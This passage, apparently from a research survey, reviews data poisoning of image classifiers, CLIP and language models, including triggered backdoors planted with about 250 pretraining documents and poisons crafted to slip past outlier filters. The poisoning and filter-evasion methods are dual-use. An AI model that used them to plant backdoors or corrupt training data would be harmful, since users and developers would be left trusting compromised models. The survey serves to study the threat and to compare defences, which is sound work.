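The attack often works on architectures other than the one used to craft the poisons. Poisons crafted on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time against two quite different networks, although poisons crafted on one of these, VGG13, did much worse against ResNet20. Huang and colleagues also uploaded poisoned data to Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains classifiers without revealing how. With 250 poisons, 0.5% of the dataset, the attack succeeded in more than 15% of runs.

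All the poisons in these tests came from the class that the adversarial label named. This limits how much of the data an attacker can poison when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes of equal size, the limit is 0.1%. When Huang and colleagues spread the poisons evenly over all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the attack succeeded only 40–50% of the time, even with 5,000 poisons.

In another experiment, the attacker poisoned the target's own class and accepted any wrong label. This worked in at least 95% of runs, but the attacker was again allowed to poison 5,000 images, which is every training image in that class.

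### Matching the gradient of a mislabelled target

Geiping and colleagues found a method that needs less compute. If an attacker could add the target to the training set with the wrong label, its gradient would move the weights in a certain direction. A clean-label attacker cannot add it, but can craft poisons whose combined gradient points the same way.

Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss on the target with the adversarial label, and $g_i$ the gradient of the loss on the $i$-th poison with its correct label. The attack minimises

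$$1 - \frac{g_t \cdot \sum_i g_i}{\lVert g_t \rVert\, \bigl\lVert \sum_i g_i \bigr\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the expression is zero when they point in the same direction. It ignores the gradients' lengths because these change a lot during training. The formula is closely related to the influence function, which also multiplies the target's gradient by a training example's gradient but puts the inverse Hessian between them.

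A gradient descent step of size $\alpha$ with gradient $g$ changes the loss on the mislabelled target by about $-\alpha\, g_t \cdot g$, where $g_t$ is the gradient of that loss. If the angle between $g$ and $g_t$ is less than 90 degrees and the step is small enough, the step moves the model's prediction for the target closer to the adversarial label. Geiping and colleagues prove that training on the poisoned data lowers the target loss at every step as long as the total gradient stays at less than 90 degrees to $g_t$.

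The attack cannot guarantee this alignment, because it matches the gradients only for one set of weights, taken from a network the attacker has already trained. But when Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment while a victim's network trained, it stayed positive on average with the poisons and became negative without them.

On CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons and a pixel limit of 16, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time against ResNet-18, a standard network, trained from scratch. This was averaged over ten targets, with eight victim networks for each. In the same test, MetaPoison succeeded 43% of the time, the bullseye objective 4% and feature collision 1%. The last two make poisons for fixed features, but they can still work on a simpler network. With a pixel limit of 32 and a six-layer network, the bullseye objective succeeded 79% of the time and feature collision 53%, compared with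 86% for gradient matching.

The attacker has to account for data augmentation. In one comparison, the attack succeeded every time when the victim trained without augmentation. The success rate fell to 33% when the victim used augmentation and the attacker had ignored it. It rose to 91% when the attacker applied random shifts, crops and flips while crafting the poisons.

Success also depends on the pixel limit and on how well the attacker's network represents the victim's. With 500 poisons, a pixel limit of 8 and a different set of 100 targets, poisons crafted on one ResNet-18 succeeded against 45% of targets when the victim also used a ResNet-18. The rate fell to 36% for MobileNet-V2, which has a similar structure, and to 8% for the dissimilar VGG11. When Geiping and colleagues crafted the poisons on two networks of each type, the rates were 49% for ResNet-18, 38% for MobileNet-V2 and 35%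 for VGG11. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can therefore avoid much of the drop by crafting poisons on several architectures, provided the victim's is among them.

Gradient matching was the first of these attacks to work against networks trained from scratch on all of ImageNet. Crafting the poisons took less than four hours on one graphics processor, whereas Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would take over 500 days. When the attacker could alter 0.05% of the training images and change each pixel value by at most 8, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against ResNet-18.

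That budget is about 640 of ImageNet's 1.28 million images. They all come from the class named by the adversarial label, which has only about 1,300 images, so the attacker has to alter about half of the class. On CIFAR-10, 500 poisons are a tenth of their class. An outsider who posts images on the web might manage to poison half of a rare ImageNet class, but is unlikely to do so for a common one.

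Geiping and colleagues also used Google Cloud AutoML to train models on a poisoned copy of ImageNet, with twice the poisoning budget and a limit of 32 on the change to each pixel value. In five runs with one target, the adversarial label was always among the top five predictions but ranked first only once.

### Poisoning images that have no labels

In semi-supervised learning, the victim has labels for only a small part of the training set, sometimes just 40 images. During training, the network guesses labels for the rest and learns from those guesses.

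This lets an attacker insert the target itself, since there is no label for anyone to check. The attacker only has to make the network guess the wrong one. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, does this with a chain of blended images. It starts at a labelled image $x'$ of the class that the attacker wants, and each image in the chain has the form

$$(1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x_t,$$

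with $\alpha$ rising from 0 to 1. The network first learns the correct label of $x'$. It then guesses the same label for the next image, which looks almost identical, and trains on that guess. The label spreads along the chain in this way until it reaches the target. In one run, the network had learned the first image after ten passes through the data and gave the target the wrong label after 80.

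The images have to be close together along the whole chain. The best arrangement was three times as dense at the labelled end as at the target's end. When Carlini put too few images near the target, the label spread only about 90% of the way there.

On CIFAR-10, with 40 labelled images and poisons making up 0.1% of the training data (about 50 images), the attack succeeded in seven of eight attempts against FixMatch, the most accurate training method in the study. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%. Across three datasets and three training methods, the attack succeeded in 67% of attempts with 0.1% poisoned data and 91% with 0.5%.

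A larger experiment with 1,600 pairs of images had a success rate of 51%, but Carlini had halved the unlabelled data and shortened the training to make it feasible. In the main tests he poisoned the same share of each dataset, whatever its size, so they don't show whether success depends on that share or on the number of images in the chain.

Carlini found that more accurate training methods were easier to poison, probably because they learn more from the unlabelled images. Older methods with an accuracy of about 60% were rarely vulnerable. With 4,000 labelled images instead of 40, the attack succeeded only once or twice in eight attempts against two of the methods, but still seven times against FixMatch.

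The attacker normally needs to know one of the labelled images. Without that knowledge, and with a budget of 1%, the attack gave the target the adversarial label in about half of the attempts and another wrong label in the rest.

A person looking through the data might notice the blended images, so Carlini also made a chain with an image generator, which produces more natural intermediate pictures. This attack succeeded in nine of ten attempts at a budget of 1%.

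He says clean-label attacks on labelled data require poisoning 1% of the data, whereas his attack uses 0.1%. However, gradient matching often succeeded on ImageNet with only 0.05%, so poisoning unlabelled data does not always take a smaller share of the data.

### Poison counts and success rates

The success rates in the table are not directly comparable, because the experiments differ in their pixel limits, their targets and what the attacker knew about the victim. In the polytope rows, the attacker did not have the victim's own weights.

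| Attack | Training | Poisons | Share | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Last layer only | 1 of 1,800 | 0.06% | 57% |
| Feature collision | Last layer only | 1 of 1,801 | 0.06% | 100% |
| Feature collision with overlay | Fine-tuning | 50 of 50,000 | 0.1% | About 60% |
| Convex polytope | Last layer only | 5 of 500 | 1% | About 50% |
| Convex polytope in several layers | Fine-tuning | 5 of 500 | 1% | Over 60% if the architecture is known |
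| Bullseye polytope | Last layer only | 5 of 500 | 1% | 43% |
| Bullseye polytope | Last layer only | 25 of 500 | 5% | 75% |
| MetaPoison | Fine-tuning | 25 of 50,000 | 0.05% | 100% |
| MetaPoison | From scratch | 500 of 50,000 | 1% | 40–90% |
| Gradient matching, pixel limit 16 | From scratch | 500 of 50,000 | 1% | 90% |
| Gradient matching, pixel limit 8 | From scratch | 500 of 50,000 | 1% | 45% |
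| Gradient matching on ImageNet | From scratch | About 640 of 1.28 million | 0.05% | 80% |
| Chain of blended images | Semi-supervised (FixMatch) | About 50 of 50,000 | 0.1% | 7 of 8 attempts |

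## Poison counts in large models trained on web data

Developers train large models on far more images and text from the web than ImageNet contains. Nobody checks most of this data, so an attacker has little reason to use correct labels. How practical an attack is at this scale depends on whether it needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of poisons.

### One image among millions of captioned pictures

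CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learns from pictures with captions instead of labels. One network turns pictures into points in a space, and a second does the same for captions in the same space. Training brings each picture close to its own caption and pushes it away from the captions of other pictures. To classify a picture, a user writes captions for each class, such as "a photo of a basketball", and chooses the class whose captions are closest to the picture.

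In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked models of this kind by adding copies of the target image to the training data, each with a differently worded false caption describing the adversarial class. The wording varies because training could match an image to a single false caption by moving only the caption's embedding, but when there are several different captions, it is simpler to move the image's embedding.

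Three poisons among the 3 million pairs in the Conceptual Captions dataset succeeded 40% of the time, with 1,000 possible classes. In a second dataset of 15 million pairs, 15 poisons succeeded 20% of the time. Poisons made up only 0.0001% of the pairs in both cases, although the model processed each one 30 times because training made 30 passes through the data.

Carlini and Terzis conclude that the larger dataset is not much harder to poison. However, their two results do not show that the number of poisons needed stays constant, since five times as many poisons succeeded only half as often in the larger dataset. The datasets also differ in content, and all the targets came from the same source as the smaller dataset. Each success rate comes from at most 32 trained models, so part of the difference could be chance.

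A backdoor took about a hundred times as many poisoned images as an attack on a single target. After training on 300 poisoned images that carried a small patch (0.01% of Conceptual Captions), the model gave the attacker's label to half of the test images with the patch. The difference may be because the model only has to memorise one picture for a single target, but for a backdoor it has to learn that the patch matters whatever else is in the picture.

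Carlini and Terzis also tested the backdoor on datasets of different sizes from the same source. With 300 poisons, the effect was about the same at 50,000 training pairs as at 3 million. With 75 poisons, the backdoor worked well up to about a million pairs and weakened at two and three million. Adding clean data therefore weakened the backdoor only when the attacker had barely enough poisons. Carlini and Terzis did not run this test for a single target.

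### About 250 documents for a trigger

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. They then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran the largest experiment on poisoning during pretraining, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model normally received 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens, about 22 times as many as the smallest.

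Souly and colleagues scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test this, they compared the model's output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger, using perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is. When perplexity rises by 50, the text is already noticeably garbled.

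With 250 documents, the increase was more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the greater dilution of the poisons. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The backdoor again appeared after roughly the same number of poisons. They trained every configuration with three random seeds, making 72 models in total. These results are good evidence that dilution has little effect, but for a fixed model size they cover only a fourfold range of pretraining data.

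The fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues cover a much wider range of dataset sizes. In one, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to answer in German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the fine-tuning set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a curve to their fine-tuning results in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, so it barely changes over this range. They caution that other curves would fit as well.

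The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, mattered more than the amount of clean data. Lowering it to a sixteenth of its value raised the number of poisons needed for 80% success from 20 to 90, so the number is "near-constant" only for a given way of training.

Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. A more important limit here is that all of these attacks used a trigger, and none changed the answer to a single question that the attacker left unaltered.

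Clean text hardly ever contains an invented trigger phrase, so more of it provides no evidence against the association that the poisons teach. Similarly, no clean example affects the one-poison backdoor of Peinemann and colleagues. But the web contains correct statements about well-known facts, and a larger dataset contains more of them. An attacker who wants a false answer to a common question may therefore need a number of poisons that grows with the dataset, and the figure of 250 is not an estimate for that attack.

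### Later tests of the constant number

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), the poisons make a fine-tuned model reveal its training data. With 100 poisons, one model reproduced between 6.5% and 7.5% of the tested examples almost word for word, whether the fine-tuning set had 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 examples. Results for a second model were similarly steady. The number of poisons needed was again nearly constant, but the tests covered only a fourfold range of dataset sizes and a different kind of attack.

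*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a case in which dilution did matter. The poisons taught a model to answer Michael in German without affecting its answers to control prompts. With 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisons were enough for the attack to work on Qwen3-8B (eight billion weights), but 400 were not. With 500 poisons, adding more clean examples weakened the attack once the average batch (the examples in one training step) held less than one poison. With 1,500 poisons, the best success rate in each run was between 42% and 62% for every amount of clean data, up to 400,000 examples. As with the 75 poisoned images of Carlini and Terzis, dilution defeated attacks that used close to the minimum number of poisons.

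Clean data could even help this attack. After training on 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, Qwen3-8B showed the behaviour at most 4% of the time.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) instead measures poison as a share of the training data, but it studies attacks on a model's overall quality, not on a single prediction.

### Wrong answers to ordinary inputs

*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks meant to make language systems err on a chosen phrase that ordinary users write, such as the name of a film or a product. Such an attack is broader than one aimed at a single target because it affects every input that contains the phrase. It is still closer to a single-target attack than a backdoor with an invented trigger is, because the attacker does not alter any input.

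The simple version of the attack uses false examples that contain the phrase. Anyone who notices the errors can search the training data for the phrase and delete these poisons. Wallace and colleagues therefore developed a concealed version. Their program starts from the simple poisons and replaces one word at a time, choosing replacements by their estimated effect on the trained model one step later, much as *MetaPoison* does for pixels. It continues until no word of the phrase is left. (For the translation task, they allowed the word "coffee" to stay.)

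| Intended error | Do the poisons contain the phrase? | Poisons | Training examples | Share | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews of a James Bond film count as positive | Yes | 50 | 67,439 | 0.07% | 100% |
| Same | No | 50 | 67,439 | 0.07% | 49% |
| Model writes negative text about the iPhone | No | 150 | About 50,000 | 0.3% | Nearly 20% |
| "Iced coffee" becomes "hot coffee" in translation | Yes | Just over 30 | 160,239 | 0.02% | 100% |
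| Same | Not in full | 150, with repeats | 160,239 | 0.09% | Over 40% |

The review classifier's accuracy on other inputs fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. In the translation task, concealed poisons succeeded less than half as often as unconcealed ones, even when there were five times as many. Wallace and colleagues used only one dataset size for each task, so their results do not show how the number of poisons needed grows with dataset size.

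The pretraining evidence that comes closest to targeting a single answer is about preferences between rival companies. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) added 40 short question-and-answer texts for each of three pairs of companies, favouring one company in each pair, for example Boeing over Airbus. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, then tested whether the models assigned a higher probability to each of 20 new texts per pair than to the same text with the names swapped.

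Unpoisoned models favoured the attacker's choice 52–55% of the time. In the largest model, poisoning 0.001% of the tokens raised this from 52.5% to 63.7%, and poisoning 0.1% raised it to 71.5%. The 0.001% share is about 520,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues contained.

Graf and colleagues report their results by share. Since all their models trained on about 40 tokens per weight, it is also possible to compare runs with similar numbers of poisoned tokens:

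| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens | Share | Increase in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 260,000 | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 280,000 | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 2.6 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 2.8 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |

A tenfold fall in the share made little difference as long as the number of poisoned tokens stayed about the same. This suggests that the number can matter more than the share even without a trigger. However, the larger model may learn faster, which is also a weakness of Souly and colleagues' main comparison. The unpoisoned models also had almost no preference between the companies, so the poisons did not have to overcome a well-supported answer. Even if the poisons change which of two sentences is more probable, the model might not recommend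 Boeing to a user.

Attacks need far fewer malicious documents when a system looks up documents as it answers. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per question. Those documents never enter the training data, so the result is not evidence about poisoning a model's weights.

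### What is left after later training

The effect of poisoned pretraining data also has to survive fine-tuning. In the study by Graf and colleagues, instruction tuning on clean data removed most of the effect on preferences. In the largest model, the increase fell from 11–19 points to 2–3 points across all three shares. With 20 new texts per pair of companies, a difference this small could be noise. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect at the highest share.

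Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They then fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for training against harmful behaviour. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero. These examples directly contradict the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know which answer an attacker has changed cannot write such corrections.

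*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a triggered behaviour learned in pretraining survived later training on clean data. The behaviour persisted more strongly in larger models, and it still appeared occasionally when only 0.0005% of the pretraining data was poisoned. By contrast, the preferences that Graf and colleagues implanted faded more in larger models. The experiments used different poisons, amounts of poison and measures of success, so it is not clear whether the trigger explains the difference.

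### How a defender can still benefit from more data

The near-constant number of poisons that Souly and colleagues found does not contradict the Lethal Dose Conjecture, because they trained one model on all the data and the conjecture is about the best possible method. Under the conjecture, the best defence might tolerate a number of poisons that grows in proportion to the dataset.

Their own figures illustrate the gap. Suppose a developer splits the largest training set, which has 260 billion tokens, into 21 parts and trains a model with 600 million weights on each. Each part has about 12 billion tokens, the usual amount for a model of that size. For a question with a short answer, the developer takes the answer that most of the models give. If all 21 would be right without poisons, the attacker has to change the answers of at least 11.

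One model of this size withstood 100 documents but not 250. If those numbers hold for each of the 21 models, the same attack would take between about 1,100 and 2,750 documents, even if the attacker could choose which part each document goes to. With twice as much data, there would be 43 parts and the attacker would have to change 22 models, so the number of documents needed would also double. Against a single model, it would stay near 250.

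A guarantee must also hold against stronger attacks than this one. If one document were enough to change a model's answer, 11 documents would change the vote, so the developer could guarantee a correct answer only against up to ten. Ten is far below 250, but the developer of a single model cannot guarantee anything from the experiments. A drawback of the vote is that the answers come from models with 600 million weights instead of one with 13 billion.

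### Getting poisons into web data

A small number of poisons is a threat only if an attacker can get them into the training set. Anthropic argues that getting them in has always been a greater obstacle than the number of documents needed.

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, and the images at those addresses can change after someone compiles the list. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) showed that attackers could control a modest fraction of such a dataset by buying expired domains. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* puts the cost of controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 images, at about 60 dollars. Carlini and Terzis used only 15 images on a dataset of 15 million. Even if the number needed for a single target grew in proportion to the dataset, 400 images would be enough for LAION-400M.

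Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could change up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open collection of pretraining text. Graf and colleagues estimate that comments left by visitors could reach the final training set through 0.13% of crawled web pages, after losses in text extraction and quality filtering. They simulated this without posting on real sites, whose protections might stop many attempts. Their estimate also applies to only one filtering procedure, and companies that keep their procedures secret may filter more strictly.

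Attackers have poisoned real systems. Wallace and colleagues name Gmail's spam filter and Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Tay's users changed its behaviour in general, and spammers want a filter to pass messages in bulk, so neither case is an attack on one chosen prediction. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* reports that a check at the time found nobody exploiting expired domains to poison image datasets.

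## Outlier filters and other tested defences

A developer who cannot keep poisons out of the collected data can try to delete them before training, or train in a way that weakens their effect. Few of these defences come with a guarantee. The evidence for most is that they stopped particular attacks, and this evidence is stronger if the attacker knew about the defence and tried to get around it.

### How the filters work

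An outlier filter scores every training example for how unusual it is and deletes those with the highest scores. The main filters differ in what they count as unusual:

- The centroid filter computes the average position of each class in feature space and deletes the examples furthest from the average of their own class. It catches poisons that lie far from the class whose label they carry.
- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and deletes the examples with the highest loss. It catches poisons that contradict the rest of the data, such as a lone copy of the target with a false label.
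- The neighbour filter finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each example in feature space and deletes the example if its label is not the most common one among them. It catches poisons that sit among images of another class.
- The spectral-signature filter finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most and deletes the examples furthest out along it. It catches groups of poisons that all deviate from their class in the same way.
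- Activation clustering splits the features of each class into two groups and deletes the smaller group. It catches poisons that form a cluster of their own.

Researchers developed the last two in 2018 to find backdoor poisons, which often share a trigger. Even against backdoors, the results are mixed. *SAGE* reports tests on four clean-label backdoors, each using 500 poisons among 50,000 images. Activation clustering cut the success rate of one attack from 91% to 4%, but lowered accuracy by five percentage points. The other three attacks, in which the images to poison were carefully chosen, still succeeded 89–94% of the time.

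### Why clean-label poisons leave little trace

A clean-label poison has the correct label, so a network can usually fit it with low loss. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) tested filters that drop the examples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence during training. The filters deleted many clean images and missed poisons that the attack depended on.

The changes to the pixels are also small. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each value by at most 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of at most 1.74. A typical CIFAR-10 image is about 14 away from the average image. Moving it by 1.74 in an unrelated direction increases that distance to about 14.1, a change too small for any centroid filter working on pixels to detect. *SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and also missed over 86% of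 the poisons that had altered pixels and correct labels.

A small number of poisons hardly affects the statistics of a class. If a share $q$ of the class is displaced by a distance $D$ in some direction, the variance in that direction rises by about $q(1-q)D^2$. When $D$ is three standard deviations, 500 poisons in a class of 5,000 images raise the variance by 81%, and the spectral filter has a good chance of finding the direction. Five poisons raise it by 0.9%, much less than the ordinary differences in variance between directions.

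Monitoring accuracy does not help either. In the *SAGE* experiments, undefended networks with 500 gradient-matching poisons in their training data classified about 95% of test images correctly, although the attack succeeded on 75–100% of its targets. Defenders could look for the training images that most affect the target if they knew which image it was, but only the attacker knows that.

### Poisons built to pass the filters

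In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks that take the filters into account. They tested five filters, including the centroid and loss filters and one that deletes examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour of any label. Each filter deleted the most suspicious 5% of each class. The attacker could add poisons equal to 3% of the clean data and did not know which filter the defender would use.

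The attacker can pass the filter based on distances to neighbours by placing the poisons close together. If six poisons are nearly identical, each has five very close neighbours, however far the group is from the clean data. Clustering also helps the attacker pass the loss filter, because a model is more likely to fit a group of similar examples than a single odd one.

Koh and colleagues proved that clustering the poisons need not make them less effective. For a support vector machine or logistic regression with two classes, any weights that the attacker can reach with a given number of poisons can also be reached with copies of just two points, one for each label. The proof assumes that the filter's limits are fixed and enclose a convex region for each class, and that the attacker can use fractions of a copy. Adding a little noise to the copies keeps a defender from finding them by searching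 for duplicates.

Evading the centroid filter requires a different method because a small cluster of poisons hardly moves the centre of a class. The attacker repeatedly moves each poison in the direction that increases the model's error. If a step takes a poison past the filter's limit, the attacker moves it back to the nearest permitted point.

To get past the loss filter, the attacker first finds *decoy* weights, which make many errors on the test data but fit the training data fairly well. The attacker then chooses poisons that have a low loss under the decoy weights and pull training towards those weights. If training ends near the decoy, the poisons have a low loss and the filter keeps them. Without decoy weights, one of the attacks raised the error on Enron emails only to 10% against the loss filter.

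With it, the attack raised the error from 3% to 24% even against the best of the five filters. On film reviews, the error rose from 12% to 29%. Another attack raised the error on photographs of dogs and fish from 1% to 8% but hardly affected a classifier of handwritten ones and sevens. These results agree with the limits Steinhardt and colleagues had computed, which were low for the two image datasets and high for the text.

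The attacks depend on accurate information about the defender. When the defender used a different loss function than the attacker assumed, or trained for only a single pass, the loss filter removed much of the damage. Under the centroid filter, a stronger penalty on large weights generally increased the damage, because it left the model less able to fit both the clean examples and the poisons.

The attacks in all these experiments targeted overall accuracy, and the poisons could have false labels. Two of the three attack methods also work against a single target without modification, but Koh and colleagues did not test them that way. Their results show that a filter can fail against an attacker who plans for it, but not how many poisons it takes to change one prediction when a filter is in use.

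A filter may still increase the number of poisoned points needed for an attack, even if those points can pass it. In the earlier example with classes A and B, a filter around class B's true centre raised the number from one to 101.

### Finding collisions in feature space

Feature collision leaves a trace in feature space that is not visible in the pixels. For example, if the target is a fish, the poison is labelled "dog" but its features lie among those of fish.

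*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) therefore applied the neighbour filter in the feature space of the victim's pretrained network. The paper tested the filter on CIFAR-10 against two attacks, using only poison sets that had worked against an undefended network.

The test against feature collision used 16 sets of 50 poisons. The nearest-neighbour filter, which examined each image's 5,000 nearest neighbours, found 799 of the 800 poisons, deleted 0.6% of the clean images and stopped every attack. The centroid filter found only 395 poisons. It deleted the most distant 1% of each class, about 50 images, so it could have caught nearly all the poisons if they had been the furthest from their class centroid. Accuracy was 74.6% with either filter.

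Tests of the convex polytope attack used a retraining set of 500 images and 102 sets of five poisons each. With $k = 50$, the neighbour filter found all 510 poisons and again stopped every attack. It deleted 4.3% of the clean images, and accuracy was 93.9%, compared with about 94% for ordinary training. The centroid filter found 509 poisons here but deleted 9.1% of the clean images.

A filter can stop an attack without finding every poison. Deleting a random 10% of the images stopped a third of the polytope attacks. With five poisons, random deletion removes at least one about 41% of the time, so the stopped attacks probably often failed after losing only one or two.

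Aghakhani and colleagues tested the neighbour filter against both polytope attacks. It had to delete 26 training images to stop the attacks completely, whereas the centroid filter had to delete 50. The bullseye version resisted both filters better than the original did. In all these tests, the attacker did not know about the filter.

### How poisons can protect one another

An attacker who knows about the neighbour filter can use more poisons and put them close together. Suppose $k = 50$ and the attacker places 27 poisons labelled "dog" in a tight group around a target fish. Each poison's 50 nearest neighbours are the other 26 poisons and 24 fish. The most common label is "dog", by 26 to 24, so the filter keeps all 27 poisons.

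With 26 poisons, each poison has 25 neighbours with each label. Peri and colleagues' algorithm keeps an example whose label is tied for most common among its neighbours, so these poisons also survive. With 25 poisons, each has 24 neighbours that share its label and 26 that don't, so the filter deletes all of them. In this example, the filter increases the number of poisons needed for a collision attack from as few as one to 26.

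Peri and colleagues recommend setting $k$ to between one and two times the number of images in a class. With $k = 5{,}000$, the size of one CIFAR-10 class, a group of poisons surrounded only by fish must contain 2,501 poisons to pass the filter. That is 5% of the training set and about half of a class. In a retraining set with 50 images per class, the recommended minimum is $k = 50$, and 26 poisons are enough.

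Increasing $k$ further makes the filter delete clean images, because each image's neighbourhood then extends beyond its own class. Test accuracy fell slightly once $k$ exceeded twice the class size and sharply once it exceeded four times the class size.

The attacker can also use fewer poisons by choosing a target near the boundary between two classes, because genuine dogs nearby share the poisons' label. If 40% of the clean images around the target are dogs and $k = 50$, ten poisons are enough to pass the filter. Each one's neighbours then include the nine other poisons and about 16 genuine dogs, which together make up half of the 50.

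The filter also works badly if the target's class is small, because there are too few correct images to outvote the poisons. In tests by Peri and colleagues, it stopped fewer attacks when the target's class had less than 70% as many images as the other classes. Copying the small class's images until all classes were the same size restored nearly perfect protection.

A larger gap in the defence is that *MetaPoison* and gradient-matching poisons do not have to be near the target.

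### Dropping images with isolated gradients

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* describes EPIC, a filter for these attacks that compares gradients. During training, the gradients of effective poisons move away from those of their class and towards the gradient the attacker wants. Early on, before the network has learned the wrong answer, the poisons' gradients also become very different from one another, so each effective poison is isolated among the gradients of its class.

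EPIC chooses representative examples from each class and assigns every other example to the representative with the most similar gradient. It then drops the representatives that have no other examples assigned to them, and repeats the process during training. According to *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, only some of the poisons in a gradient-matching attack are effective, and EPIC removes these while keeping most clean images.

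*SAGE* reports a separate test of EPIC with less encouraging results. On CIFAR-10 with 500 gradient-matching poisons and a pixel limit of 16, EPIC dropped about 20,000 images, including 41% of the clean images but only 60 (12%) of the poisons. The attack's success rate still fell from 95% to 5%. Those 60 may have been the poisons that mattered, but training on only 30,000 images might also have weakened the attack.

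### Cleaning with a few verified examples

Unlike other filters, the method that *SAGE* proposes uses a few training images that a forensic expert has confirmed are clean and a few confirmed to be poisoned. The CIFAR-10 tests used 22 such images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisons. Earlier defences with verified data used 100 to 10,000 images and assumed that all of them were clean. In one case, a single poison among 100 supposedly clean images made a detector worse than guessing.

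The method first trains a network on a different set of photographs, so that images of the same kind have similar features. It then compares every unverified image with the 22 verified ones and computes

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the features of images $i$ and $j$, $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, and $\tau$ sets how much the closest matches dominate. It deletes the image if $\hat g_i$ is at least one half. With 20 clean images and two poisons, this happens only if the two poisons have, on average, at least ten times as much weight as the clean images.

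The table compares three filters on 500 poisons among 50,000 images, with a pixel limit of 16 and 20 targets for each attack. The victim retrained a pretrained network in the bullseye tests and trained from scratch in the others.

| Attack | Filter | Poisons deleted | Clean images deleted | Success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye polytope | None | 0 | 0 | 100% | 94.6% |
| Bullseye polytope | Deep k-NN | 176 | 188 | 0% | 93.9% |
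| Bullseye polytope | EPIC | 481 | 8,756 | 15% | 94.6% |
| Bullseye polytope | SAGE | 496 | 336 | 0% | 93.8% |
| Gradient matching | None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| Gradient matching | Deep k-NN | 39 | 186 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Gradient matching | EPIC | 60 | 20,115 | 5% | 87.9% |
| Gradient matching | SAGE | 480 | 417 | 5% | 89.9% |

With 20 targets, a success rate of 5% means one successful attack, and even zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

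The gradient-matching rows are hard to interpret because the defended networks were probably trained differently from the undefended one. Deep k-NN deleted only 225 of 50,000 images, but accuracy fell by almost five points, far more than losing 0.4% of the data should cause. The difference in training may explain part of the fall in success rates. It would also explain how Deep k-NN could stop most of the attacks while leaving 461 of the 500 poisons in place. The counts of deleted poisons don't have this problem, and by that measure SAGE is clearly the best of the three.

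SAGE also cut feature collision's success rate from 15–35% to zero. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, it found about half of 250 bullseye poisons and reduced their success rate from 30% to 10%. It was less effective against the four backdoors, which still succeeded 13–46% of the time, down from 90–94%.

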